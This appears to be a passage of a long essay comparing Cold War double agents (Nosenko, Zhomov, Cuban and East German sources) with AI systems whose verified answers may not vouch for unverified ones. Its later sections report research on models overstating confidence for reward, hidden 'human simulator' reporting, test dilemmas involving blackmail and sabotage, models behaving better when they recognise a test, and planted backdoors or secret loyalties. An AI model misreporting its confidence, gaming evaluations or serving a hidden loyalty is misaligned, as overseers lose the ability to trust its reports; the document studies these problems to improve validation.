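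The CIA's Soviet division applied the same reasoning to people Nosenko recommended. He suggested that the CIA try to recruit two old friends, Vladimir Suslov, a senior official at the United Nations in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a Soviet diplomat in Paris. Both drank heavily, had marital problems and enjoyed living abroad, and the CIA had reliable, independent confirmation that they might be open to an approach. In a memorandum of 7 July 1964, the division wrote that information about Suslov from other sources supported "our suspicion that he is being offered to us".

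Four months later, Richard Helms, who was in charge of the CIA's clandestine operations, asked what the division hoped to gain from Vakhrushev if it believed the KGB was offering him. Bagley and a colleague replied that they could accept whatever the KGB chose to give up and then separate the true from the false. Helms pointed out that they had already spent months trying to do that with Nosenko. The CIA did try to approach both men, but Hart could not establish how hard it had tried.

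Hart thought the damage went beyond individual cases. Intelligence services usually test a report by checking whether independent sources confirm it, but if every Soviet source might belong to the same deception, none can be assumed independent. The Germans would have been right to think this way about their agents in wartime Britain, nearly all of whom did answer to one committee. The CIA had no comparable evidence about its Soviet sources. In 1968 its inspector general criticised the Soviet division for repeatedly presenting the Soviet services as constantly working against the agency and almost never missing an opportunity.

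Suspicion also spread to agents who supported Nosenko. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer who travelled abroad under a false identity, worked secretly for the CIA in the 1960s. Tom Mangold recounts in *Cold Warrior* (1991), his biography of Angleton, how Loginov's support for Nosenko helped persuade Angleton's staff that Loginov was false too. South Africa arrested Loginov in 1967 with the CIA's help, and two years later he went back to the Soviet side in a prisoner exchange. The CIA later decided he had been genuine.

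The CIA could not easily replace people like these. Hart found that almost all its important sources inside the Soviet and Warsaw Pact governments between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. He mentions Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who became one of the West's most valuable spies. Penkovsky had such difficulty getting American officials to accept him that he wrote to the Queen and President Eisenhower. His difficulty came before Nosenko appeared, so the dispute about Nosenko cannot explain it, but it shows how easily a cautious service could have lost its best source.

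In July 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, completed a study of sources and volunteers whom Angleton had condemned as provocations. He concluded that most had probably been genuine, and Orleans agrees. Some of the others may well have been dangles, so Angleton's suspicion probably kept out a few real deceivers along with the honest volunteers. Nobody knows how many more people might have come forward if the CIA had treated earlier volunteers better. Gerber's paper gained influence after Angleton's forced retirement in 1974 and helped make the Soviet division more willing to take on sources again.

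## How true reporting misled the CIA in the 1980s

By 1987 Burton Gerber, whose study had helped make the CIA willing to accept Soviet volunteers again, was in charge of its Soviet division. In the previous two years the division had lost most of its Soviet sources, many of whom the KGB had executed, and its officers were trying to find out why. They could blame some of the losses on Edward Lee Howard, a former colleague who fled the United States in September 1985, but they soon realised that he could not have caused them all. The House Intelligence Committee's *Report of Investigation* (1994) reprints the CIA inspector general's summary of the other explanations they considered: mistakes by the agents or their handlers, a breach of Moscow Station (the CIA's office in the American embassy) or its communications, or a traitor in the CIA.

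The traitor was Aldrich Ames, a counterintelligence officer in the Soviet division. In June 1985 he had sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen agents, and the KGB now wanted the CIA to blame the losses on something else. Orleans describes an early attempt to mislead the CIA, relying on published accounts because the files remain secret. Between March and October 1986 an anonymous "Mister X", who said he was a KGB officer, sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn. He blamed the loss of one agent on a technical break-in at Moscow Station. The CIA later concluded that Mister X did not exist, and its own tests found no sign of a break-in to its communications.

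### A volunteer on the night train

In May 1987 Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief in Moscow, was on the Red Arrow, an overnight train to Leningrad that he took regularly. In the last car a man passed him some documents, including recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. In a long, anonymous note, the writer said he was an officer of the KGB's Second Chief Directorate, the domestic branch in which Nosenko had served, and that he supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. He said he was frustrated with the Soviet system, his marriage was failing, and he wanted to leave for America. He offered to spy for the CIA in return for its help.

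The note also explained how they would communicate. On Friday evenings Downing should park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas, leaving his car unlocked and his briefcase inside. The volunteer would get into the car on the pretext of searching the briefcase for diplomatic mail and leave documents in it. Downing could reply by putting a specially marked envelope in the briefcase. The CIA agreed. Downing went out every Friday, but the volunteer came only about once a month, and Downing could not predict when.

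The Soviet division code-named the volunteer GTPROLOGUE and took more than two years to learn that he was Aleksandr Zhomov. Zhomov's superior had reportedly told him the previous December to plan "something special" for the Americans.

In June, Zhomov predicted that the KGB would soon send Moscow Station a series of false volunteers, chosen to interest the Americans, so that the station would have no time for real ones. Volunteers matching his descriptions appeared in July and over the next four months.

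Zhomov also delivered a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with the fate of each. He said the Second Chief Directorate had caught them all through brilliant surveillance, helped by the CIA's carelessness.

| What Zhomov supplied | Could the CIA check it? | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the Downings, and a description of his job | The photographs at once, the job only gradually | Yes |
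| His reasons for volunteering | Not until another officer defected in 1989 | No |
| Forecast of false volunteers | Yes, from July 1987 | Yes |
| List of arrested agents | Largely, against what it knew of its losses | Yes |
| Explanation of the arrests | Only by finding the real cause | No |
| KGB assessments of Downing and his predecessor | Hardly | Unknown |

The CIA could check much of the true material within months but could not check the two important falsehoods. Zhomov also had excellent access, since he really was a KGB officer doing roughly the job he described.

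Orleans writes that the KGB passed the false explanation after the forecast had established Zhomov's good faith, but he dates the delivery of both to June, before the first false volunteer appeared. If the dates are right, the CIA already had the false explanation when events began to confirm the forecast. The order may not have mattered much, because a successful forecast can make claims the source has already made more credible.

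### Confirmation made to order

Zhomov had put his forecast in writing, and an outsider could hardly have guessed its details. When it came true, the CIA could be fairly sure that he was not inventing reports from street gossip, but the KGB itself decided whether the forecast would come true.

Suppose a genuine officer's forecast of this kind would come true 80% of the time, because his superiors might change their plans, while a controller who sends the volunteers himself can make it come true every time. The likelihood ratio of genuine to controlled is then 0.8, so the confirmation is slight evidence that the source is controlled. The KGB arranged months of events to make one source look reliable. The British had done this on a smaller scale when they set off a bomb in a food store for Mutt and Jeff to report.

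The forecast also harmed the CIA because it was true. The leaders of the Soviet division feared that if Moscow Station turned the false volunteers away, the KGB would suspect somebody had warned the Americans. To protect Zhomov, they told the station to accept the volunteers. Its officers soon spent most of their time running agents they knew were false and expected no reliable intelligence from. The KGB thus achieved, with the CIA's knowledge, the purpose Zhomov had attributed to the campaign.

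Orleans calls the campaign costly for the KGB, but most of that cost was probably effort. The KGB had never needed these volunteers to pass as genuine, so it lost little when Zhomov exposed them. The list of arrested agents also revealed little, because the CIA already knew about most of its losses. An officer applying the cost test might have been impressed that Zhomov had betrayed an entire KGB operation, without considering that the KGB might have mounted it for that purpose.

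### The officer the KGB would never send

Zhomov's rank also counted in his favour. Gerber's 1971 study had found no case of the KGB using one of its staff officers as a dangle, which it avoided for fear that he might really defect with what he knew about the service. Within the Soviet division, this finding gradually became a rule of thumb that the KGB did not dangle staff officers. FBI agents had separately reached much the same view. Orleans found nothing to suggest that Gerber had meant his finding as a guarantee.

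The evidence could not support such a strong rule. If the KGB had used a staff officer for one dangle in ten, a random sample of twenty dangles would still have a 12% chance of including no staff officers. The sample was probably not random either, because the CIA would have recorded a staff officer who deceived everyone as a genuine source rather than a dangle.

The rule could also work only while the KGB did not know about it. Ames had held several posts in the division, and he later coached the KGB on how to improve its dangles. Orleans thinks Ames probably described the staff-officer rule. The first sources Ames had betrayed included several dangles whom the CIA had recognised but kept running, hoping to learn what the KGB wanted. He reasoned that the KGB would not punish its own people, but naming them helped the KGB work out what had given them away.

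Once a controller knows that the other side trusts a certain kind of volunteer, he has a reason to send one. He may still hesitate if the volunteer could defect, and the CIA's rule depended on that risk. The CIA applied the rule to Zhomov, but the KGB had largely removed the risk by keeping him in Moscow, where it controlled the streets, and by designing a contact plan with no long meetings. His job gave him an excuse for refusing such meetings, because his own surveillance teams would notice if he disappeared.

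### Reasons to doubt him

After his opening deliveries, Zhomov never again provided anything "certain to hurt" the KGB. A man in his position should have been able to report a great deal about its work against Americans, but he claimed only limited access to such information, as earlier dangles from inside the KGB had done.

Counterintelligence officers in the Soviet division wanted to ask him questions to test whether he was genuine. He gave "vague or improbable" answers to those they managed to send. When a question was hard, he said he was saving his most sensitive information until the CIA had got him safely out of the country. He claimed he was spying in order to leave, yet he never asked when the CIA would get him out.

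Zhomov also decided when contact took place. A case officer normally tries to make an agent depend on him, but here the CIA depended on Zhomov and could pressure him only by ceasing to cooperate or threatening to expose him. Officers in the KGB's own foreign-intelligence arm would have recognised the pattern, because they regarded a volunteer who immediately offered to spy and arrived with a complete communications plan as a likely dangle.

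Zhomov's stated motive lost credibility in November 1989, when Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the Second Chief Directorate, defected in New Jersey. Papushin identified Zhomov from a photograph and described him as happily married and devoted to his daughter, but gave no sign of knowing that Zhomov was a double agent. Because Papushin apparently did not know what depended on his answer, he had less reason to distort it than someone the CIA had asked directly about Zhomov's loyalty.

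Another warning was that the KGB handled two of the false volunteers so carelessly that they were obviously under its control. Moscow Station attributed the carelessness to the Second Chief Directorate's usual poor work and kept running the two volunteers. But Zhomov's explanation for the lost agents could be true only if the same directorate was extraordinarily skilful.

None of these signs was conclusive on its own. A genuine spy in Moscow would have good reason to avoid meetings and might well keep something back until he was safe. The KGB had chosen a role in which many of a deceiver's habits would also make sense for an honest man. The signs deserved more weight together, but they were not fully independent because the contact plan explained several of them.

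Some of the division's leaders resisted asking Zhomov sharp questions because the questions might "make him mad". The CIA could have lost an exceptional source that way if he was genuine, but the fear of losing him also protected him if he was false, and it grew with his apparent value. Orleans suspects that "the hunger", case officers' term for the desire for a spectacular success, also played a part. Paul Redmond, Gerber's deputy at the time, later complained that CIA officers in this period refused to believe that their cases might be controlled, particularly when promotions were involved. The Abwehr's officers had faced similar temptations.

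A more respectable reason to continue was that Gerber and Redmond had decided at the start that Zhomov would be useful either way. If he was genuine, he would be a valuable source, and if he was a dangle, his reports would show which subjects the KGB wanted to lie about. This was sensible, but the officers could get the second benefit only if they acted on their suspicions. Zhomov said most about the lost agents. If he was controlled, the KGB was trying to hide how it had caught them, which would have made a traitor inside the CIA more likely.

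### The offer of escape

By April 1990 only five people at headquarters knew the details of the case. They took an informal vote after each exchange with Zhomov. A majority thought him genuine in only about half of these votes, and the group was still undecided after three years of reports.

The division therefore offered him what he said he wanted. Richard Stolz, head of the CIA's clandestine operations, approved the plan on 5 April on the recommendation of Milt Bearden, Gerber's successor. Zhomov would travel to Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki, using an altered American passport. He agreed, supplied photographs and collected the passport from a hiding place in Moscow. He was due to leave Russia on 10 July.

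Zhomov had not reached Helsinki by 14 July, so Mike Cline, the new station chief, and his wife took the Red Arrow train to Leningrad in case Zhomov tried to explain. That night a man, possibly Zhomov, slipped Cline's wife an angry note. The writer said that the identity the CIA had provided was too dangerous to use, and that he would have to lie low and would get in touch when it was safe. In Leningrad the Clines were under unusually heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was openly among the watchers. The division's leaders concluded that the KGB had controlled him from the start.

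This was a better test than another request for information, because the KGB could pass it only by putting a staff officer in American hands. Suppose the CIA had thought Zhomov equally likely to be genuine or controlled, and had given a genuine volunteer a 70% chance of completing the journey and a controlled one a 5% chance. His arrival would have raised the probability that he was genuine to 93%. His failure to appear would have raised the probability that he was controlled only to 76%, because a genuine volunteer might also have stayed at home out of fear. The note and Zhomov's conduct in Leningrad supplied the rest of the evidence.

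Through the test, the KGB learned one of the CIA's escape routes and received a sample of its altered passports. The CIA could hardly have offered escape to every agent in Moscow whom it doubted without making the route useless for those who needed it.

### What the deception achieved

Several CIA officers had doubts about Zhomov. Gerber and Redmond were suspicious in May 1987, and Gerber was still sceptical when he left the division in 1989. Bearden had doubts too, though he resisted some of the counterintelligence officers' criticisms. According to Orleans, nobody in the division ever accepted the story of the Second Chief Directorate's brilliance as fact. At most they thought it a possible explanation worth investigating, partly because officers in Moscow already feared that the KGB had developed surveillance they could not detect.

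The CIA's failure was that, even while it doubted Zhomov, it kept Moscow Station busy with false agents, paid him "a good deal of money" and let him observe how it worked. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* puts the payment at an estimated $1 million, a figure Orleans considers unproven.

Sergey Fedorenko, a former academic whom the Soviet authorities had allowed to leave the country, was a genuine volunteer who also suffered. In 1989, apparently because of what Zhomov had reported about dangles, the CIA discarded Fedorenko's information on the ground that the KGB might be controlling him, which it was not. Ames was one of the few people in the agency who argued that Zhomov's warnings did not apply to Fedorenko.

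If the KGB's main aim was to gain time for Ames, it may have succeeded. CIA investigators did not begin to look at him until November 1989, as one of several suspects, and did not concentrate on him until the spring of 1991. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. But the agency might have been slow even without Zhomov, and nobody knows how many months he added. In November 1985 its most senior counterintelligence officer had assured the Senate that "We have never found a real 'mole' in CIA", and added that he doubted they had missed one. This repeated the mistake behind the staff-officer rule, since a successful mole would not have been found. The House Intelligence Committee blamed the delay on poor coordination, lax supervision and investigators who failed to pass important leads to their superiors.

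### Cuba and East Germany

In 1987, the year Zhomov first made contact, the CIA began to discover that Cuba had deceived it much more completely. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected that year and revealed that about four dozen of the CIA's Cuban agents had been working for Havana. In July, Cuban state television broadcast a six-part series with secretly filmed scenes of American diplomats picking up bags and making marks on benches. The Washington Free Beacon, summarising a journal article by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, puts the number of double agents revealed on television at 27.

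The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference that ten of them then held. They displayed radios hidden in a briefcase, a picnic basket and two toolboxes, and said the CIA had given them the radios. One man said the CIA had awarded him a medal at the suggestion of its late director, William Casey. The agents gave inconsistent reasons for coming forward. They first said that the CIA had already detected them, then that they wanted to expose its plots, and finally that Havana had feared they were about to be exposed. The last reason is the most plausible, because Aspillaga could identify them to the Americans.

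It is less clear how the Cubans acquired so many double agents. MercoPress (2012) reports that Brian Latell, a former US national intelligence officer for Latin America who wrote a book about the case, believes Fidel Castro ran all four dozen personally and preferred young recruits who were "malleable and enthusiastic". The CIA's *Castros Secrets*, a review of the same book, says instead that Cuban intelligence discovered the CIA's spies and turned them, though it also sent the agency false ones. All ten agents at the press conference said they had worked for Havana before they met the CIA, but this account was also more flattering to them than having been caught and turned.

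The difference matters for judging a record, because an agent whom the Cubans turned might have earned his reputation honestly before he changed sides.

In East Germany the deception may have been total. Markus Wolf, who ran the country's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent there had either changed sides or worked for it from the start. He said they supplied "carefully selected information and disinformation". He had identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent double agents for him to recruit. Two former officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, made a similar claim in a 2009 book.

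These men were describing their own triumphs, and Wolf could not have known about an American agent whom his service had failed to detect. But former American officials support much of the story. Bobby Ray Inman, once the CIA's deputy director, said the problem had lasted more than twenty years, and Robert Gates, a former director, said double agents in Cuba and East Germany had duped the agency. Fischer goes further and argues that from 1961 to 1989 the CIA knew only what Wolf wanted it to know about East Germany. At most, that could be true of what the CIA's agents there reported, because the agency also collected intelligence in other ways. Fischer had sued the agency in 1996 over his treatment after he criticised its handling of the Ames case, so he had a stake in the matter, though his figures may still be right.

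Fischer counts nearly a hundred false recruits in Cuba, East Germany, the Soviet Union and, later, Russia. The Cuban and East German cases seem to have come to light mainly through people who had worked for the controllers. No published account suggests that the CIA uncovered either group by finding too many errors in the agents' reports.

### Doubts that did not reach the reader

Controlled sources kept influencing American intelligence after individual officers had begun to suspect them. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, CIA director John Deutch (1995) said that Ames, by revealing the CIA's agents and methods, had allowed the KGB to pass "carefully selected 'feed' material" through agents it controlled. The CIA had then sent some of their reports to senior officials without saying that it knew or suspected the KGB controlled the sources.

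The reports that lacked a proper warning covered the years 1986 to 1994. Thirty-five came from sources the CIA believed to be double agents, and another sixty came from sources it only suspected. Some reached Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, and at least one reached Bill Clinton before his inauguration. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the mid-level officers responsible thought they had screened out the disinformation.

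To do that, they would have had to know which uncheckable statements were false. Readers who did not know about the suspicion had even less chance of spotting the false ones.

The effect on policy seems to have been smaller than the first headlines suggested. Members of Congress feared the reports had led to billions of dollars of unnecessary military spending, but a Pentagon review found no weapons purchase made solely because of them. Deutch later said the reports had still played a substantial part in framing the debate.

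### Testing more than the reports

In 1987, in response to earlier cases, the CIA began developing a formal procedure for reviewing its agents. It introduced the procedure throughout its clandestine service in 1991 as the Agent Validation System, to make sure officers tested every source thoroughly for hostile control. The CIA still sent out reports from suspect sources without warnings until 1994. In 1995 Deutch promised a "revitalized" system that would involve analysts and counterintelligence officers from the beginning of each case. He also said the agency would reward officers for the quality of the agents they recruited rather than the number.

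Orleans lists six traditional methods of validation. Moscow was a difficult place to use any of them, as the KGB had intended:

| Method | How it applied to Zhomov |
|---|---|
| Compare his reports with other sources | The KGB created the events that confirmed his forecast |
| Set him specific tasks and tests | He evaded hard questions, but the offer of escape was informative |
| Collect intelligence about him | Papushin contradicted his account of his marriage |
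| Give him a polygraph test | Impractical without a long meeting |
| Recruit sources inside the service that might control him | Ames had betrayed the CIA's best Soviet sources |
| Put him under surveillance | He supervised the people who followed the CIA's officers |

Only the first method depends mainly on whether a source's reports are true, and it misled the CIA most in this case. The useful evidence came from asking Zhomov to do something the KGB could not allow and from questioning a man who knew him. The other methods have limits too. Ames passed a polygraph while the CIA was searching for its traitor, and a defector who vouches for a source may himself be controlled by the opposing service.

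The KGB was in a better position to test its own source. During 1990 Ames warned his handlers that the CIA had an agent called GTPROLOGUE, not knowing that the KGB controlled the agent. Orleans suggests that the handlers may have treated this as a check on him, since they could compare his account with what Zhomov's side of the KGB already knew. It would have been an unusually good check because Ames could not tell that they knew the answer. Also, if the CIA had secretly been controlling him, it would have been reluctant to betray what might be its best source in Moscow. His accuracy on this subject was therefore also some evidence of his loyalty.

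Few services can arrange such a test, so Orleans recommends using as many of the six methods as a case allows. He concludes that "production alone should not be taken as a solid indication of bona fides", however valuable the source appears. He also advises services to repeat the assessment for as long as they run the source.

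## Why an AI reporter's checked answers may not speak for the rest

Suppose an intelligence service uses an AI system to study satellite photographs of a foreign military base. Each day the system counts the vehicles and judges whether the units are preparing to attack or only exercising. Analysts can check the counts against the photographs, and over a year they find that 98% are right. They can seldom check the judgments of intent before the answer matters. How much should the accuracy of the counts make them trust the judgments?

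People rely on what an AI reporter tells them without being able to check it all. The worry with a human source was that a controller might supply accurate counts so that the other side would believe him about intent. An AI system can go wrong in much the same way if somebody has tampered with it, or if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. But its answers about intent may also be worse than its counts when nobody is deceiving anyone, either because the question is harder or because its training rewarded answers that people found convincing.

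### When ability runs out

Counting vehicles and judging intentions take different skills, so a system may be excellent at the first and poor at the second, like a source who works in the motor pool and has never met the general. This difference arises without a controller or any knowledge of which answers the analysts will check. The checked answers are better only because questions that people can check easily are often easy for a system to learn to answer. Developers can find many photographs with a known number of vehicles, but few for which anyone has established what the commander intended.

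This would do less harm if the system declined to answer when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures guessing: it is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

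Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

Analysts could easily miss a high guessing rate if they looked only at answers they could check. Suppose a system knows the right answer to 95% of the checkable questions and 40% of the uncheckable ones, and guesses wrongly on the rest at one of these rates:

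| Guessing rate | Checkable answers that are right | Uncheckable answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 53% |
| 50% | 97% | 57% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 87% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 93% |

The percentages leave out questions that the system declines. In the first row, it answers 98 of every 100 checkable questions and gets 95 right, while it answers 76 of every 100 uncheckable questions and gets 40 right. These rates are illustrative, and a model that guesses often about facts may not guess equally often about intentions. Still, a three-point gap in the checked record can occur alongside a gap of about forty points in the unchecked answers.

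A low guessing rate does not by itself make a system useful, since a model could get a rate of zero by declining every question. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the company's tests of Fable 5.1 and its twin, Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor. It therefore gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

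Artificial Analysis blames guessing on the way most tests award marks. They give marks for right answers and deduct none for wrong ones, so a model and its developer can only gain from an attempt. The firm's own index deducts marks for wrong answers. A system doesn't know some answers because its ability is limited, but whether it then guesses depends partly on what its developers rewarded.

### Asking a system how sure it is

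The analysts could ask the system to state its confidence in each judgment. *The Confidence Game*, which models AI advisers that differ in honesty and ability, gives a reason to be careful with the reply. In its model, a user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent to try it. The fee is a smaller burden than the effort, but the agent may fail. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports what it knows, while a strategic one tries to earn as many fees as it can.

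The user learns whether the agent can do a task only if she assigns it. The agent's report of its confidence therefore affects what goes into its record. If the agent admits low confidence, she will probably do the task herself, and the failure that would have damaged its reputation never happens.

The model has no equilibrium in which every agent reports honestly. If they all did, the user would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, because she would assume the agent had reported honestly. A strategic agent would then start to bluff, since it could claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose none of its reputation if it failed. The Abwehr gave its agents the same opportunity when it treated their false reports as honest mistakes.

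The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, and on 56% of those it would probably fail. They also tried real multiple-choice mathematics questions, on which the model had to estimate its own chances:

| | Asked directly | Asked within the game |
|---|---|---|
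| Average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Answers that were right when it reported confidence of at least 0.90 | 87% | 74% |

In the game, the model's confidence was about half as informative about which answers were right. The researchers calculate that a user who trusted reports like those measured in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the model distorted its reports could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

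The experiment rewarded delegation, so its results show how a model responds to an incentive that ordinary use may not provide so directly. Such a model is closer to a fabricator than to a double agent, because it gains from being used and no one else is directing it. The user also has trouble telling whether it is dishonest or just bad at the work. Admitting low confidence makes it look more honest but less capable.

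### When training rewards what graders can check

Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that graders approve of. Graders can tell whether a vehicle count is correct, but they may only be able to tell whether a judgment of intent is convincing.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video people like. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. Yet the system could hardly have predicted that video without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem is how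 to get this information out of the system.

The obvious method is to add a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The developers train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two components that this training might produce:

- A *direct translator* takes what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
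- A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases people believe the truth, so the direct translator and the human simulator answer every question alike. They differ when the system has tampered with the camera in a way people can't detect. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

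Under Bayes' rule, each correct answer in training has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between the direct translator and the human simulator, so even a thousand such answers give the developers no evidence about which one they have. If the graders sometimes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, which is the wrong component. For example, if they mark 10 of 1,000 questions incorrectly, the direct translator disagrees with them on those ten and scores 99%, while the human simulator repeats their mistakes and scores 100%.

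The graders unwittingly play the controller's part, since they determine which answers succeed. The human simulator always gives the answer a person would believe, so it tells the truth wherever people can discover the truth, without needing to know which answers will be checked. Random checks can catch a spy who cannot predict them, but they would catch the human simulator only if some covered cases that had fooled people at the time.

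The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to reward components whose answers are more variable, for example because they respond more to changes in the system's internal state. A human simulator could get round this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations that fit the video, which would make its answers more variable but no more truthful.

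These failures are hypothetical, because Christiano and colleagues count a training method as inadequate if they can describe one plausible case in which it would fail. They don't claim to know which component real training would produce, and they find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would lead to honest answers on hard ones. They show that a human simulator could get a perfect score, but they don't estimate how often one would arise.

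Experiments on behaviour give some idea of how easily good results on one kind of case can fail to carry over. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked at Anthropic with a test that puts models in fictional dilemmas. A model might have the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They tried several kinds of training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4:

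| Additional training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with fuller reasoning about ethics | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the improved material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which an AI advises people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated the bad behaviour on the test but did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misaligned behaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The 22% result had been a sign of a wider problem, which remained after the training even though the test no longer revealed it.

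The advice examples worked better. They looked quite unlike the test, and the model trained on them also did better in the audits. A low test score is therefore better evidence of how a model will behave in other situations when its developers have not trained it on cases like those in the test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test's. The released model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

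Two models can generalise differently from the same examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values their developers intended them to have. Models trained on different documents could then go through identical training in good behaviour and end up with different values. This resembles the problem of the two components in the vault, because the examples alone did not determine what the model would do elsewhere.

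### When the model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only when someone is checking. It would then be playing the controller's part itself, and it could predict which answers people will check as well as it could recognise tests. In the satellite example it would hardly need to recognise tests, since anyone familiar with the analysts' work could guess that they check reported counts more often than reported intentions.

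*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each beat their own company's older ones.

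Models can do this when asked. A model at work may never consider whether a prompt is a test, or may consider it without writing anything down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, a simple statistical method could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with a score above 0.7.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of a behavioural audit. A judge then scored how strongly this awareness seemed to shape the model's choices. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the scores linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts,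 compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when it is told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

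peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and reports the comparison for only one task. The line may also have acted as a reminder to behave, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was trying to fool a tester. For someone relying on the result, the reason may not matter much. An announced test would have found a fifth of the shortcuts that the model otherwise took.

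*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other studies, which disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In 2025 Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their awareness of a test, and found that the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied between models. In 2026 Knecht and colleagues added or removed written remarks about being tested from models' reasoning, and found little or no effect on the answers. These differences may arise partly because a model's ability to recognise a test and its tendency to act on that recognition vary independently, a finding cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

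Developers have known for some time that a model may recognise when it is being tested. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus remarked during a test that an odd sentence might be there to see whether it was paying attention. By October 2025 Anthropic had stopped trusting its blackmail test and the companion scenarios, and it withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on them. Its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the model had often remarked that it was in a test, and that the test consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios". In 2026 an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

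The similarity of the test scenarios matters as much as the model's skill at recognising them. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise one. A single test has only a 2% chance of catching it, but a hundred unrelated tests would have an 87% chance. If the hundred tests are variants of one scenario, the model will probably recognise all of them or none, and the chance of catching it falls to about 20%. With three scenarios it would be about 49%. A hundred good results can all result from the model recognising one scenario, just as ten true reports can all result from one decision by a source's controller.

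Imperfect recognition of tests also limits a model disposed to misbehave. If it misbehaves only when it is sure it is not being tested, it will mistake some real use for a test and behave well. If it is less careful, it will sometimes misbehave during a test. Scores below 0.9 suggest that current models would still face this tradeoff fairly often. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

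### When someone has planted a loyalty

The closest parallel to a double agent is a model that someone has secretly trained to serve an outsider. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes three ways to subvert a model. An attacker can give it a general political bias, which testers can detect fairly easily because it appears in many answers. He can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when the model encounters a particular phrase and may stay dormant throughout testing. Or he can give it a secret loyalty, so that it covertly advances the interests of a person or organisation without needing a fixed phrase or response.

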